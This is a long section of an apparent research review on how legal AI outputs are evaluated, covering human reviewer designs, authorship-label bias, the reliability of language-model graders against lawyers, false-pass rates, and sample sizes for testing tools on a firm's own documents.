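When a task has no single right answer, human reviewers usually score the outputs. They notice some faults better than others, and their scores depend on the study's design, how much time and legal knowledge they have, and who they think wrote the text.

### What each design can detect

| Design | Good at detecting | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rating each output on a scale | Large differences in quality | Small differences, if most marks are near the top |
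| Ranking several outputs | Which output readers prefer | Whether any of them is good enough to use |
| Choosing the better of two | Small differences, once researchers pool many choices | Faults that both outputs share |
| Counting errors | False statements and wrong citations | Omissions, unless the reviewer has a list of what to expect |
| Editing the text until it is usable | How much work a draft saves or costs | Errors that the editor doesn't notice |

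Ratings are not very informative when most outputs get similar marks, as in the Italian tax study. The same problem arose in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of European Court of Human Rights cases. Three annotators rated legal reasoning from 1 to 5. Their scores were within one point of each other at least 87% of the time, but their chance-corrected agreement was only about 0.1. The experts in *LP-Eval* (2026) rated 200 model-written legal propositions from 1 to 3 on three qualities, and gave most of them a 3 on each.

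Researchers can test whether reviewers notice poor outputs by planting some with known faults and counting how many each reviewer catches. *JudgmentBench* did something similar by giving attorneys outputs constructed at three levels of quality.

Having reviewers choose between two outputs avoids the problem of some marking more strictly than others, but they have to pick a winner even if both outputs are bad. Salinas and colleagues therefore let the contracts professors flag harmful answers separately. The way researchers combine the choices can also change the ranking. In head-to-head comparisons, NotebookLM tied with one professor and beat all the others. But a Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each participant's strength from all the choices together, ranked the best professor above NotebookLM.

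Lawyers who are given no instructions check work in different ways. One lawyer whom Enguehard and colleagues interviewed compares each sentence of an answer with the contract, which exposes false statements but not a missing exception. Another first identifies the key elements, such as five exceptions, then checks that the answer includes them all.

*Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) removed this variation by giving reviewers a narrower task. Seven licensed Korean lawyers decided, for each of 300 legal issues, whether a model's response had covered the issue and reached the correct conclusion. They worked in two groups that marked the same responses without communicating. This design doesn't record faults outside the listed issues.

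Editing gives the most practical result because it can be measured in hours, as in the test of BART's drafts of civil rights summaries.

### Indian law students compare models with a junior lawyer

In *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India*, Hemrajani (2025) had advanced law students rate work on a single consumer dispute, about a customer who found an insect in a drink. Five models available in April 2024 and a lawyer with one year's experience each did five tasks: summarise the case papers, write an advice email, draft a complaint, find at least five relevant cases and write a judgment. The lawyer had six hours per task and could not use AI.

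The students rated each output from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, accuracy and comprehensiveness. They also had to guess whether a person or an AI had written each output, without knowing that a person had written one set.

| Task | Highest rated | Lawyer's result | Students who thought the lawyer's work was human | Students who thought Claude 3's work was human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Claude 3 | Last | 27% | 61% |
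| Advice | GPT-4 | Last | 48% | 27% |
| Complaint | Claude 3 | Close behind Claude 3 | 61% | 61% |
| Research | Lawyer | First | 36% | 33% |
| Judgment | Claude 3 | Behind the models | 24% | 52% |

The students noticed invented cases in the research task, and a manual check found that every case the models had cited was invented or inapplicable to the facts. But they may have missed similar errors in the judgments. One student praised Claude 3's judgment because it "accurately recalls case law and applies it correctly". Hemrajani does not report a check of the cases cited in the judgments, and Claude 3 had found no usable cases in the research task.

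The students had little time to look anything up. The survey took 2 hours 15 minutes on average, or four and a half minutes per output if each student rated all 30. In that time they had to read the output, give three scores, make the guess and write an explanation. That is long enough to judge whether a text is clear and well organised, but not to check whether its law is correct.

The lawyer's summary lost marks for being too brief, although the instructions asked for only one page. Hemrajani suggests that the lawyer may have written less because the task was an exercise, or that the models' more detailed summaries may have raised the students' expectations. One of the three criteria was comprehensiveness, which also favoured detail.

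Hemrajani reports 50 participants, but only about 33 can have judged one of the outputs, because 18 students made up 55% of those who did. The other percentages also fit a group of 33. Because the study involved only one junior lawyer and one simple dispute, it is weak evidence of how lawyers in general compare with models. It is more useful as evidence of what students rate highly when they have a few minutes per text.

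### Whether students can stand in for lawyers

Few studies have had law students and practising lawyers mark the same texts, and the closest ones used human-written texts. In the GPT-4 study of statutory interpretation, the law students' agreement with the two legal scholars varied so much that only some of the students were fair substitutes for the scholars.

Studies that use both groups often pool their marks. *AIReg-Bench* (2025), a test of whether models can assess compliance with the EU's AI Act, had six annotators who were law students, law graduates or qualified lawyers, and three of them reviewed each excerpt. The annotators' overall agreement was 0.65 on Krippendorff's alpha, but this figure does not show whether the students differed from the lawyers.

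The law students in *LegalWorld* (2026), which simulates whole legal cases, rated the authenticity of each stage almost a point higher on average than a model grader did. The students may have been lenient, or the grader may have been too strict. Lawyers' ratings of the same cases would have helped to show which.

Legal training seems to matter less when reviewers have written guidelines. Wang (2011), in *Accuracy, Agreement, Speed, and Perceived Difficulty of Users' Relevance Judgments for E-Discovery*, asked four law students and four library science students to find the relevant documents among 400 from two litigation collections. Each group found 65% of the relevant documents on average. The law students correctly rejected 88% of the irrelevant ones, and the library students 82%. Individual results varied much more, from 26% of the relevant documents for one law student on one topic to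 88% for another on a different topic.

A reference answer can also reduce the legal expertise a reviewer needs. In the Korean statute study, *Beyond Case Law*, two of the authors marked answers using the official reply and the relevant documents. They reached a kappa of 0.88, and the paper argues that this work did not require specialised legal training.

Experienced lawyers can also disagree with each other. In *Variations in Assessor Agreement in Due Diligence* (Roegiest and McNulty, 2019), nine lawyers marked passages on five topics in 50 contracts. They mostly agreed on where the relevant text was, but less on where it began and ended. Roegiest and McNulty found no strong differences between lawyers with more and less due diligence experience.

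In *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (2024), senior lawyers agreed with each other least about the issues in contracts, scoring 0.72 on Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency. Junior lawyers scored 0.77, and reviewers at outsourcing companies scored 1, the maximum. The outsourced reviewers may not have been the most accurate, because people who follow the same checklist can all miss the same issue. Cronbach's alpha also tends to rise with the number of reviewers, so groups of different sizes are hard to compare.

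On this evidence, law students are reasonable reviewers of clarity, and of accuracy when they have a reference answer or a precise definition. The evidence gives much less support for using them to judge whether advice omits an exception or relies on outdated law. A study that depends on student reviewers could have practising lawyers re-mark a random sample to show how far the two groups differ on the study's task.

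### When reviewers believe that an AI wrote the text

Harasta, Novotná and Savelka (2024), in *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI*, tested whether an authorship label alone changes the marks a document gets. They wrote two one-page acknowledgements of debt in Czech without using AI, one of about 200 words and the other of about 250. Both met the legal requirements.

Of the 75 people who completed the survey, 42 were law students and 33 were lawyers. Everyone saw both documents, one marked "AI-generated document" and the other "human-crafted document" in the header and footer. People had written both, but the participants did not know this. The short document had the AI label for 39 participants and the long one had it for the other 36, so the researchers could separate the effect of the label from the effect of the document's quality.

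The table shows the average marks, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

| | Labelled human | Labelled AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, short document | 4.50 | 4.00 | 0.50 |
| Correctness, long document | 4.87 | 4.44 | 0.43 |
| Language, short document | 4.44 | 4.11 | 0.33 |
| Language, long document | 4.64 | 3.85 | 0.79 |

For correctness, 35 participants scored the document labelled human higher, 7 scored the one labelled AI higher, and 33 scored them equally. For language, the counts were 43, 6 and 26. Both results were statistically significant.

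The label lowered the marks students gave for correctness by 0.62 points and the marks lawyers gave by 0.31. The difference between these two effects was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that lawyers are less biased than students.

In their comments, no participants criticised either document for failing to meet the legal requirements, whichever label it had. They complained about structure, wording and missing detail, which depend more on personal taste. Yet their marks for correctness fell by about half a point when the label changed.

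An effect of that size could change the result of a comparison between models and lawyers. In the Indian study, the lawyer's complaint scored about 3.9, and the three weaker models' complaints scored between 3.2 and 3.6. If the students had known which complaint was the lawyer's, that knowledge alone could have produced a gap like that.

The survey took place in early 2024, before many lawyers used AI routinely, so the effect may be different now. It covered only one simple type of document. Participants saw the two labels side by side and had to score "the AI-generated document", so they may have guessed the purpose of the study.

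Removing the labels is necessary but may not be enough, because reviewers can guess the source from the style. In the contracts study, the researchers matched the AI answers to the professors' in length and structure (Stanford University, 2026). In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) copied eight models' essays for a mock Thai bar exam into the same kind of answer booklet that the 42 human candidates had used, and did not tell the examiners that any of the candidates were models. The models averaged 13.1 points out of 30 and the human candidates 12.0.

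Researchers who ask reviewers to guess who wrote each text should collect all the marks first. Otherwise, guessing about one text may make reviewers more suspicious of the next.

### Length, fluency and fatigue

The Czech experiment also suggests that longer documents get higher marks. Under the same label, the longer document scored about 0.4 points higher on correctness, nearly as much as the human label added. But it was also more detailed and more clearly structured, and the shorter one contained a deliberate grammatical error, so length may not be the only cause.

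Of the seven text features that Salinas and colleagues measured in the contracts study, only length was associated with winning more often. Answers that a standard formula rated as easier to read won less often, so the professors were not simply rewarding easy prose. The link with length is a correlation, and longer answers may have won because they contained more legal content. To separate the effect of length from that of content, researchers could give reviewers a padded and an unpadded version of the same answer.

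There is little evidence on fatigue. Wang found that reviewers were slower and less accurate on documents they considered difficult, but found no strong correlation between speed and accuracy. Having a second person review the documents that reviewers find difficult may therefore be more useful than rechecking the quickest decisions.

Wang's students each judged 400 documents, and the contracts professors typically made about 200 choices. Neither study was designed to test whether reviewers became less accurate as they went on. Showing them a few early items again near the end would be a simple way to check. Presenting the outputs in random order, as Hemrajani did, stops fatigue from favouring one model, but tired reviewers may still miss errors.

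### Paid raters in BriefMe

In *BRIEFME*, Woo, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could write section headings for briefs to the US Supreme Court. They wanted to compare a model grader's ratings with those of people who knew the law, but had trouble finding reliable reviewers.

The raters came from Prolific, a crowdsourcing site. They were in the United States, had degrees in administration and law, and worked in legal roles. To qualify, candidates had to answer at least six of seven test questions correctly, and 65% did. For each question, they saw a brief's table of contents with a heading missing and chose between the real heading and one from another brief. Someone who guessed would pass only about 6% of the time, but the test was a weak check of legal judgment because candidates could often find the right heading just by recognising the topic.

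In the first round, 17 raters each scored seven headings. The researchers then rewrote the instructions, disabled copying and pasting, and hired three raters for each of two tasks. Pay averaged $13.70 an hour. The raters often disagreed, and some of their justifications were generic or irrelevant. The researchers suspected but did not prove that some had used AI tools.

An author with a relevant background then scored how fair each rating was, from 1 (unfair) to 5 (fully fair). This author saw the scores and justifications from the human raters and the model grader in shuffled order, with the justifications paraphrased. For headings that summarised a section, the model grader averaged 4.6 and the human raters between 2.4 and 4.2. For headings that filled a gap in the table of contents, the model grader averaged 4.9 and the human raters between 3.1 and 4.3.

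In the study by Woo and colleagues, one author found the model grader's ratings fairer than those of low-paid crowd workers. This result is too narrow to support their conclusion that the grader is more reliable than the human raters. The research team also wrote the instructions for the grader, so the grader's ratings may have reflected that author's idea of a good heading. The author saw each score with its justification, and a persuasive justification can make a doubtful score look fair. In a stronger test, several litigators would have scored the headings before seeing anyone else's scores.

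### Errors and reasonable disagreement

When two reviewers disagree, one of them may have made a mistake, or the law may support both views. In *Inconsistent Assessment of Responsiveness in E-Discovery*, Grossman and Cormack (2011) tried to measure how often each happens. They used data from an exercise in which law students and contract attorneys decided which of about 49,000 documents matched seven requests for evidence. Research teams that disagreed with a decision could appeal to the senior lawyer who had defined what counted as a match for that request. The teams appealed about 6% of the decisions, and the senior lawyers reversed 89% of those.

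When one of the researchers reread a sample of the reversed decisions, he or she found that nearly 90% were clear mistakes by the first reviewer, although the researchers had expected most to be borderline. The senior lawyer was clearly wrong in about 5%, and another 5% or so were arguable. In one clear mistake, a contract attorney had decided that an email containing the words "I'll be shredding 'till 11am" did not match a request about the destruction of documents. One arguable case was an email about where to store original guarantees, which could count as a message about keeping documents.

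Senior lawyers are not perfectly consistent either. Grossman, the senior lawyer for the request about document destruction, later reconsidered, without seeing the earlier answers, ten decisions that Cormack had questioned. Grossman reversed three, called two arguable and confirmed five. These were the hardest cases, so the reversal rate for ordinary documents would be much lower.

Reasonable disagreement is probably more common when reviewers judge the quality of legal reasoning. In the Thai bar exam, three examiners each marked the same 15 answers on a scale of 10, using the same model answers and grading rules. They agreed fairly well on the ten answers to two of the questions (alpha 0.75), but on the five answers to the third, they agreed less than would be expected by chance (alpha −0.34).

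Three of those five answers accounted for most of the disagreement between examiners. The candidates had reached the right conclusion about a company director's authority but had not cited section 1023/1, the good-faith exception on which it depended. One examiner scored them 1, 1 and 2, and the other two gave them between 6 and 8. The grading rules award 0 or 1 for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 or 8 for one with good reasoning, but do not cover answers that omit the decisive provision.

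The strict examiner averaged 5.5 on the other 12 answers, not much lower than the other two examiners' 6.3 and 6.1. That supports Akarajaradwong and colleagues in treating the split as two legitimate readings of the rules, although three answers are a very small sample.

### When to take a majority, adjudicate or keep both views

When two reviewers disagree, researchers can ask each one for the passage or rule behind their mark and show it to the other. If one reviewer then withdraws their mark, it was probably a mistake. If both can defend their marks and there is no rule that settles which is right, the disagreement is reasonable.

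A majority vote works best for large numbers of simple labels, where most errors are random slips. In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026), at least two of three legally trained annotators chose the same label for 96% of 500 queries, although alpha was only 0.615. Three people choosing at random among three equally likely labels would produce a majority 78% of the time. A majority vote also can't correct an omission that most of the reviewers share.

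Adjudication, in which a more senior reviewer decides, is better when a source or written rule can settle the question. It suited the document requests because the senior lawyers had written the definitions. The adjudicator should see the reasons for each mark but not who gave it. They should also check a sample of the answers everyone agreed on, because an agreed list can have gaps, as the Department of Labor's did.

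When the law or the marking rules leave a question open, it is better to keep both views. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) sorts its questions by whether three annotators split 3–0, 2–1 or 1–1–1, so readers can see how models behave when people disagree. One of the disputed Thai answers received marks of 1, 7 and 8. Averaging them would give 5.3, which none of the examiners thought the answer deserved, and would hide that one examiner had failed it and two had passed it. A majority vote would treat the strict reading as a mistake.

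Researchers can instead report a model's score under each reading of the marking rules. Whoever sets the rules can also clarify them for future answers, for instance by stating how many marks a candidate loses for leaving out a decisive provision.

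## Language models as graders

*LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 649 Chinese legal questions, using a total of 12,337 yes-or-no criteria. This required about 222,000 marks, far too many for lawyers to give, so another model did the marking. Most large legal benchmarks now depend on a model grader. To check how far a grader can be trusted, researchers have lawyers mark some of the same answers and compare the results.

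### What a grader receives and returns

In LexRubric, the grader is Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model. It receives a question, a model's answer and a single criterion, and returns "true" or "false" with a short explanation. Its prompt requires "false" if the answer is too general or meets the criterion only after a lot of interpretation. A program then adds up the points, including negative points for faults such as misleading advice, and divides the total by the maximum.

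A sample output in the paper shows that even these small decisions can be difficult. The question was whether two people who dealt in counterfeit cigarettes had also committed the crime of illegally making trademark labels. One criterion, worth 7 points, required a clear "no" with no conditions. The grader marked it "true", although according to its explanation for another criterion, the answer said "no" unless further evidence showed that the two had helped to make or trade the labels. A different 7-point criterion required the answer to name other crimes that they might have committed. The grader marked it "false" because the answer only described their conduct as closer to those crimes.

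A lawyer could reasonably reverse both marks. The total would still be 31 out of 38, so anyone who compared only total scores would see no disagreement.

Other graders work with broader instructions. Some receive a reference solution and award points for general qualities, such as the use of legal provisions. In the CaseSumm study, G-Eval needed no reference summary.

### Agreement on single criteria

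For Legal Research Bench, Vals AI had three attorneys mark 341 criteria across 45 answers to 15 questions. Three candidate graders (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.6) marked the same criteria. Their agreement with the attorneys' majority verdict, measured by kappa, was between 0.71 and 0.73, while the attorneys' agreement with one another was 0.64.

This does not show that the graders were more reliable than the attorneys. A majority verdict is easier to agree with than one attorney's, because the other two outvote an individual slip. Pairs of attorneys agreed on 83.4% of the items, which implies that all three agreed on about 75%. On the rest, a grader could agree with at most two of the three. GPT-5.4 matched the majority on 87.4% of the items, so its average agreement with a single attorney must have been between 79% and 87%, depending on how often it sided with the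 majority when the attorneys were split. That range includes the attorneys' own 83.4%. On this evidence, GPT-5.4 marks about as consistently as another attorney would. (The paper's text describes the 83.4% as agreement with the majority, but its table defines it as agreement between pairs.)

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) made a fairer comparison by testing each grader against each of two experts separately. The experts marked answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 101 legal and financial tasks. The two best graders, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, had an average kappa of about 0.60 with the experts, who had 0.59 with each other. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, had 0.54. The experts were slightly ahead on macro F1, at 0.81 against 0.80, so the result is best read as a tie. The paper does not separate law from finance.

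The LexRubric grader did about as well. It gave the same mark as an expert on 79% of criteria, with an average kappa of 0.59 across three experts. The experts may have worked quickly, though, since Chen and colleagues paid the three of them about $221 in total to mark 300 answers each. That is roughly 25 cents per answer, and an answer had about 19 criteria on average. Hasty marks would lower the agreement even if the grader were right.

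Language models did less well as graders in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, the Korean study in which lawyers decided whether a response had covered each issue and reached the right conclusion. These marks gave each response a score out of 10. Agreement on the scores between the two groups of lawyers had an alpha of 0.87. Agreement with the lawyers was between 0.62 and 0.74 for GPT and Gemini models, 0.53 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.20 for Gemma 3 4B, so a detailed rubric did not make up for a weak grader.

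In the Korean study, Gemini 2.0 Flash often passed issues that the lawyers had failed, but it seldom failed issues that they had passed. It tended to treat similar legal concepts as equivalent when the lawyers did not.

### The Polish judgment-writing exam

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska et al., 2025) reports the most damaging result for model graders. The exam is for lawyers who want to join Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Candidates write a judgment on a set of facts and need 50 points out of 100 to pass. GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik 2.6, a much smaller Polish model, each wrote a judgment. The official examining committee marked all three, and so did GPT-4o, which was given the marking criteria and the official answers.

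In the table, the committee's mark comes first and GPT-4o's second.

| Criterion (maximum) | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure of the judgment (20) | 18 / 15 | 10 / 18 | 1 / 15 |
| Legal provisions (30) | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| Logical flow (10) | 7 / 10 | 5 / 9 | 0 / 9 |
| Language (10) | 7 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 8 |
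| Total (100) | 37 / 88 | 30 / 90 | 8 / 85 |

The committee failed all three scripts and scored GPT-4.1's 29 points above Bielik's. GPT-4o passed all three comfortably and scored those same two only three points apart. Most of the difference between the two graders comes from legal provisions and facts. The committee found citations to articles that do not exist and to real ones that did not fit the case. It gave every script zero out of 30 for provisions, while GPT-4o gave each one 28.

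The comparison has two flaws. The committee knew that models had written the scripts, but in the Czech experiment with authorship labels, such knowledge lowered a document's score by about half a point on a five-point scale, far too little to explain a gap of 51 to 77 points out of 100. The fourth criterion, worth only 10 points, also differed. The committee marked the logic of the reasoning, while GPT-4o was told to mark the wording of the final ruling.

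#### An old grader, broad criteria or too few scripts

GPT-4o graded all three scripts far too generously, and by the same 28 points on provisions each time, so its leniency is unlikely to be due to chance. But the scripts all answered the same case, so the study cannot show how large the gap would be on another one.

The breadth of the criteria probably mattered a lot. GPT-4o had to choose a number from 0 to 30 for legal provisions, and its prompt did not describe what would earn a low mark. According to the official answers in the prompt, the company bringing the appeal had paid a fee of 20,000 złoty instead of the correct 15,000. The committee said Bielik's judgment did not deal with the fee, yet GPT-4o gave it 28 points for provisions. A yes-or-no criterion about the fee would have made this omission much harder to overlook.

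Other models of about the same age did better with narrow criteria. GPT-4.1 matched the experts' level of agreement in PRBench, and Gemini 2.0 Flash was among the better graders in the Korean study. When the graders in that study gave each response a general score from 0 to 10, with the full court judgment as a reference, they agreed with each other less than when they marked issue by issue. This supports narrow criteria, although half of the issue-based score depends on whether the final court order is right, which is easy to agree on. The test also measured the graders' agreement with each other, not with lawyers.

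Broad criteria are the better-supported explanation, but the model's age may also have contributed, because newer models coped with fairly broad criteria in a German study. An old model and broad criteria together could be worse than either alone. Karp and colleagues could easily test this by having a current model mark the three scripts with the same prompt, and GPT-4o mark them with narrow criteria.

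### A newer grader on German exam cases

*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4-mini to grade written solutions to German law exam cases. The model received the case, a reference solution and the solution to be marked. It gave up to 100 points in total for ten qualities, such as finding the issues and applying each rule to the facts. The researchers checked the grader on 45 solutions: 15 written by people without AI, 15 by people with AI help, and 15 by models. Three reviewers from a group of five marked each solution without knowing its source.

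The grader's average mark differed from the reviewers' by only 0.01 points, in sharp contrast to the Polish exam, but errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. On individual solutions, the grader's mark was typically 10.8 points away from the reviewers' mean. Its agreement with them on whether a solution passed had a kappa of 0.60.

The grader's error was 10.8 points, while the highest and lowest of the three reviewers' marks for a solution differed by 23.9 points on average. If marks are roughly normally distributed, a single reviewer would typically be about 14 points away from the mean of the other two, so by that measure the grader was no less accurate than a reviewer.

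However, the reviewers may have been unusually inconsistent, which would make them easier to match. On the German scale of 0 to 18, their highest and lowest grades differed by 5.2 points on average. Nagl and colleagues consider this normal because an experiment by Hufeld found an average gap of 6.5. But Hufeld used 23 graders, and this gap grows with the number of graders. If marks are normally distributed, the two figures imply standard deviations of about 3.1 points for the BenGER reviewers and 1.7 for Hufeld's graders.

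Nagl and colleagues also ran a replacement test devised by Calderon and colleagues. The test leaves out one reviewer at a time and checks whether the grader agrees with the remaining reviewers about as closely as the omitted reviewer did. To pass, a grader must match or beat at least half of the reviewers, with each result statistically significant.

GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 passed on solutions that people had written, alone or with AI, each matching three of the five reviewers. Four other graders failed, two of them by a single reviewer. On model-written solutions, GPT-5.4-mini matched none of the five, and the other graders also did worse. Some of this drop may come from having half as many model-written solutions, which makes significance harder to reach. But the grader's correlation with the reviewers was also lower on model-written solutions, at 0.64 instead of 0.76. The results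 on model-written solutions are more relevant to benchmarks, which mostly use graders on model-written text.

Compared with the reviewers, GPT-5.4-mini gave lower marks to solutions that shared many words with the reference solution. It therefore did not confirm the common worry that a grader with a reference solution will reward answers for copying its wording.

### Why the same ranking can hide different scores

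Researchers often defend a grader by showing that other graders rank the tested models in the same order. In LexRubric, Chen and colleagues had three more models repeat the grading. Each agreed with the main grader on which tested model ranked higher in at least 98% of pairs, but the graders' scores agreed much less closely.

| Grader | Score for Kimi K2.6 | Score for DeepSeek-R1 | Models scoring 60% or more |
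|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B (main grader) | 75.2% | 59.5% | 12 of 18 |
| GLM-5.1 | 73.2% | 55.7% | 10 of 18 |
| GPT-5 | 72.3% | 57.0% | 9 of 18 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 67.8% | 46.6% | 6 of 18 |

A grader that takes ten points off every model doesn't change their ranking, but it can change which models reach a minimum score. The Kimi grader was between 6 and 13 points stricter than the main one, and half as many models reached 60% with its marks. Only the main grader's marks were compared with the experts', so it is unclear which grader's strictness is closer to a lawyer's. In the test of help for people without a lawyer, the best model scored 76% against a threshold of 80%, so a difference in strictness of this size could have changed whether it passed.

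High agreement on rankings is also easier to reach when some models are very weak. Four of the 18 models scored below 18% with the main grader, and every grader ranked them in the last four places. The experts marked only six models, whose scores were closer together, and agreed with the main grader on 90% of the pairs.

In the Polish exam, an extreme example, GPT-4o put two of the three pairs of scripts in the same order as the committee but passed a script that deserved 8 points.

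### Favouring a grader's own family

A grader might prefer answers from models made by the same company, perhaps because they share a style, but the evidence here is mildly reassuring. GPT-4o gave Claude's Polish judgment two points more than GPT-4.1's. In LexRubric, GPT-5 and the other three graders all ranked GPT-5.2 fourteenth. In BenGER, five other graders ranked the 12 models in almost the same order as GPT-5.4-mini did (correlations of 0.92 to 0.97). Small preferences could still exist. The Kimi grader took 7 points off Kimi K2.6, less than off any of the next 13 models in the ranking, but it took 9 off the older Kimi K2.5.

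Each of Vals AI's three candidate graders agreed least with the attorneys on answers from its own company's models. Vals AI reports that none was therefore lenient towards its own family, but this does not follow, because low agreement could mean either that the grader was too strict with those answers or that it passed too many of them. The number of criteria each grader wrongly passed for each company's models would show whether it was lenient.

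### False passes

A grader can mistakenly fail a criterion that an answer meets or pass one that it misses. The table shows these two kinds of mistake separately for Legal Research Bench, with counts calculated from the published percentages. By majority vote, the attorneys passed 231 of the 341 items and failed 110.

| Grader | Agreement with the majority | False passes, of 110 | False fails, of 231 |
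|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.4% | 19 (17%) | 24 (10%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 87.4% | 10 (9%) | 33 (14%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.5% | 11 (10%) | 35 (15%) |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini agreed with the attorneys equally often, but GPT-5.4 passed nearly twice as many of the items that the attorneys had failed. The paper reports GPT-5.4's false passes as 5.6% of all items. They were about one in six of the items the attorneys had failed, which is a more useful measure.

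Vals AI chose GPT-5.4 because its two kinds of error were more balanced and its overall pass rate was closest to the attorneys'. That is sensible for a leaderboard, where errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. When the researchers counted an answer as passing only if every mark was a pass, GPT-5.4 agreed with the attorneys on 39 of the 45 answers.

Gemini would be the better grader for a law firm that wanted a model to decide which memos need a closer look, although it produces more false fails. A false fail takes a few minutes to check, but a false pass, like a missed clause in extraction, may never be discovered, since nobody has a reason to check.

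Average agreement can be high despite this problem, just as accuracy can be high when a model misses clauses. A grader that passed everything would have agreed with the attorneys on 68% of the Legal Research Bench items. If the answers had met 96% of their criteria, as the best models' answers do on Harvey's benchmark, it would have agreed on 96%. Its kappa would be zero in both cases, but kappa does not distinguish between false passes and false fails.

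#### Using several graders

A panel of graders can reduce both kinds of error. If the three candidate graders for Legal Research Bench made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would wrongly pass about 4% of the items that the attorneys failed and wrongly fail about 5% of those they passed. Requiring all three to pass an item would nearly eliminate false passes, but it would also fail about a third of the items that the attorneys passed.

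The real gain would be smaller, because the same things tend to be difficult for different graders. All six graders in the German study did worse on model-written solutions. If three models all mistake one legal concept for a similar one, their vote will be wrong even though it is unanimous. Repeating the marking with a single grader helps even less, since it can average out random variation but not a mistake the grader makes every time. For the same reason, LexRubric uses a setting that minimises randomness, but this only makes its marks easier to reproduce, not more accurate.

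Disagreement within a panel of model graders is still useful for choosing which items lawyers review, as long as the lawyers also check a sample of the items that every grader passed.

### How many items lawyers need to mark

Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 items per reviewer for their replacement test. The German reviewers had 7 to 21 each, so Nagl and colleagues call their result promising but not established. The 95% confidence interval for the share of reviewers that GPT-5.4-mini could match ran from 15% to 95%.

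Measuring false passes takes more items, because a false pass can only occur on an item that the lawyers failed. GPT-5.4 passed 19 of the 110 items that the lawyers failed, so the 95% confidence interval for its false-pass rate is about 11% to 25%. The true uncertainty is greater because the items came from only 15 questions, and a grader that misreads one question may get several of its criteria wrong.

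To estimate a rate of this size to within five percentage points, a study would need about 220 items that lawyers had failed. If lawyers fail about a third of all items, as they did here, they would have to mark around 680 to get that many. Graders are harder to validate on better models because lawyers fail fewer items. If the model under test meets 96% of its criteria, lawyers would have to mark about 5,500.

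Researchers can test a grader on fewer answers if they include some from weaker models or plant errors, though planted errors may be easier to catch. Even if a grader caught all 100 planted errors, its true rate of false passes could be as high as 3%.

This check costs little compared with building a benchmark. In the Korean study, seven lawyers took about 13 hours in total to mark 300 issues twice. At $187 an hour, that is roughly $4 per mark, so having two lawyers mark 680 items would cost about $5,400. The items should come from as many different questions as possible, and the lawyers should mark them before seeing the grader's verdicts. Anyone who changes the grader, its prompt or the type of text needs a new sample, as GPT-5.4-mini's weaker results on model-written solutions suggest.

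## Checking a model's output in legal work

Benchmark scores can help a law firm, court or agency shortlist a tool, but they don't show how many mistakes to expect on the organisation's own work, because they come from other people's documents and prompts. In a LexisNexis survey of 543 legal professionals, which Hilborne (2026) reports in *Growing number of lawyers worried about AI errors*, 94% used AI for legal work and 83% worried about inaccurate or invented output. An organisation needs to test a tool on its own material before relying on it, and keep checking it afterwards.

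### Testing before use

Documents from a closed matter are good for testing because lawyers have already worked through them and they are unlikely to be in a model's training data. In *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, Keeling, Mangum and colleagues compared a commercial LLM tool's decisions with those of human reviewers on 1,600 documents from a client's earlier matter. The tool identified relevant documents with 89% recall and 85% precision. Its results were more mixed for sorting documents by legal issue, so a test of relevance alone would have overstated its performance.

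A basic test has four steps:

1. Draw documents at random from recent matters. Add some awkward ones, such as scanned pages and amended contracts, but report their results separately, because they would distort the overall error rate.
2. Have lawyers do the same tasks in the usual way, without seeing the model's output.
3. Have other lawyers mark both sets in a blind review, then recheck the disagreements and a sample of the agreements.
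4. Count each kind of mistake separately and compare it with a limit set in advance.

The comparison with lawyers matters because lawyers also make mistakes. A tool that misses 6% of renewal clauses is an improvement if the firm's lawyers miss 10%.

Lawyers need to address confidentiality before testing a model on client documents. Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026) advises them to find out whether the vendor keeps client data or trains models on it, and whether they should notify the client. Training on the test documents would also make later tests with them unreliable.

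### Error limits and the rule of three

Each kind of mistake needs its own maximum error rate, because a single accuracy target counts a misspelt heading and an invented case equally. That limit determines how many outputs lawyers have to check.

If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in a random sample of n outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest error rate that is still compatible with a clean sample at 95% confidence:

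p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, which divides 3 by the sample size, finding no errors in a sample of 300 shows that the error rate is probably below 1%, but not that it is zero. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, give the exact version of this approximation for any confidence level.

The limits in this table are only examples.

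| Mistake | Limit | Outputs to check, if none has the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Message filed under the wrong area of law | 5% | 60 |
| Missed termination clause | 2% | 150 |
| Summary that reverses the outcome | 1% | 300 |
| Invented authority in a court filing | 0.1% | 3,000 |

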